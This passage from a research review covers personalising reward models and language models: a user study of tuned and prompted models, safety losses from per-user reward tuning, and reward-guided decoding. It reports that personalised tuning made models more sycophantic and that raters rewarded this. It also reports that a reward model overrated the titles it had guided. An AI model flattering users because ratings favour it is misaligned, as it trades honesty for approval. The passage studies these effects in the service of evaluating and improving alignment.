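Participants had four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they wrote an opening prompt, picked the best of the four replies, and then talked to all the models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

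| Model | Picked after opening prompt | Odds of being picked, relative to generic (95% interval) | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Hypothetical weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

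Tuning on pooled feedback from a diverse population produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. Individual tuning added a statistically significant 1.46 points, but its advantage in opening choices fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). The final rankings showed no clear difference between the two tuned models.

Reply length explains part of these results. The tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the pooled model lost much of its advantage over the generic one, while the personalised model kept a significant lead. Individual tuning therefore seems to have captured more than a general preference for longer answers.

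It also made the models more ingratiating. GPT-5.4 scored the two tuned models 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy, 0.63 points higher on inclination to act like a friend, and 0.46 points higher on specificity, all on scales from 1 to 10. Participants rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. A preference model that predicted these ratings better would also capture people's liking for sycophancy, and the developer would still have to decide whether to provide it.

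The experiment didn't test a structural logit. The personalised model learned from each participant's past choices, and the models prompted with demographics were small and had simple prompts. But participants' attitudes are still relevant. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on their explicit judgements at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from information such as demographics or chat history. A developer who used θ(z) to choose someone's answers would be using one of the less popular methods.

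PRISM-X also suggests caution about the simulated results above. When GPT-4o simulated the participants and read their actual conversations, it closely recovered the models' average scores but identified a participant's favourite only 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

### Side effects on safety and reasoning

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured what a reward model can lose when it adapts to one person. They took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and tuned separate copies to individual users. Scores on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell by up to 20%. The large drops occurred when the copies were tuned on two synthetic datasets. Scores hardly changed when they were tuned on real people's choices between summaries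 of Reddit posts, where the five annotators mostly agreed.

Individual models did help the users whom the pooled model served worst. In one synthetic dataset, the majority's choice matched one user's preference only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to learn this user's preferences, an individual model learned them, and a model that shared information between users partly learned them. Developers therefore face a trade-off between serving unusual users and preserving a model's general abilities.

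Nobody appears to have tested whether a structural logit whose weights on safety and accuracy don't vary from person to person would prevent the losses that Dong and colleagues found.

### Why better predictions may not produce better answers

A reward model is useful for personalisation only if it changes what the language model writes. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with reward-guided decoding, which adjusts a language model while it writes instead of training a separate model for each user. At each step, the system adds a multiple of the personal reward to the log probability of each likely next token and picks the token with the highest total.

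They first checked whether the reward models that predicted choices best also led the guided system to score preferred answers higher. The rank correlation was only 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. None of the personalised reward models beat the pooled one at predicting PRISM choices. With one test choice per user, the pooled model was right 77.9% of the time and the personalised ones 52.8% to 74.3%. Across all test choices, the gap was smaller, with 64.5% for the pooled model and 62.7% for the best personalised one.

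The team then had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a pooled reward model that correctly ranked 85% of title pairs gave a word-overlap score of 45.96, and using a personalised one that correctly ranked only 66% gave 45.97. Giving the language model relevant examples of the researcher's earlier preferences scored higher than either, at 48.90. This is compatible with the poor result for prompting in PRISM-X, where the prompts described people instead of giving examples of their choices.

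One method's reward model scored its guided titles higher than unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles were slightly less like the researchers' own. Using the reward model to evaluate the titles it had guided would have hidden this problem.

Rezk and colleagues tested models of up to seven billion parameters and did not train a separate language model with reinforcement learning for each user. Guided decoding also requires scoring unfinished text, which most reward models were not trained to do. Better reward models might help more if they were used in another way. Word overlap is a narrow measure of whether someone would like a title.

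### When a better preference model is worth the effort

For adaptation, current evidence suggests that modelling individuals adds only a small average benefit to diverse pooled feedback. But the benefit can be large in a few conversations even when the average is small. Suppose a group-aware model differs from the pooled model on 5% of prompts, and the group prefers its answers 80% of the time on those prompts and 50% of the time on the rest. Its overall win rate is then 51.5%. A developer would need about 4,400 comparisons from different people for that lead to reach twice its standard error, but only about a dozen if all the comparisons used the affected prompts.

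The audit can identify prompts where the pooled reward conflicts with a reward adjusted for the group. A developer could train one language model with the pooled reward and another with the adjusted reward, collect answers from both on these prompts, and ask members of the group to compare them blind. If they prefer the adjusted model's answers, the disagreement estimated by the structural logit matters to them. If they don't, the estimate could be wrong, or it could be correct but training didn't carry it into the model's answers. Testing the adjusted reward on new human-written answers would help to distinguish these causes.
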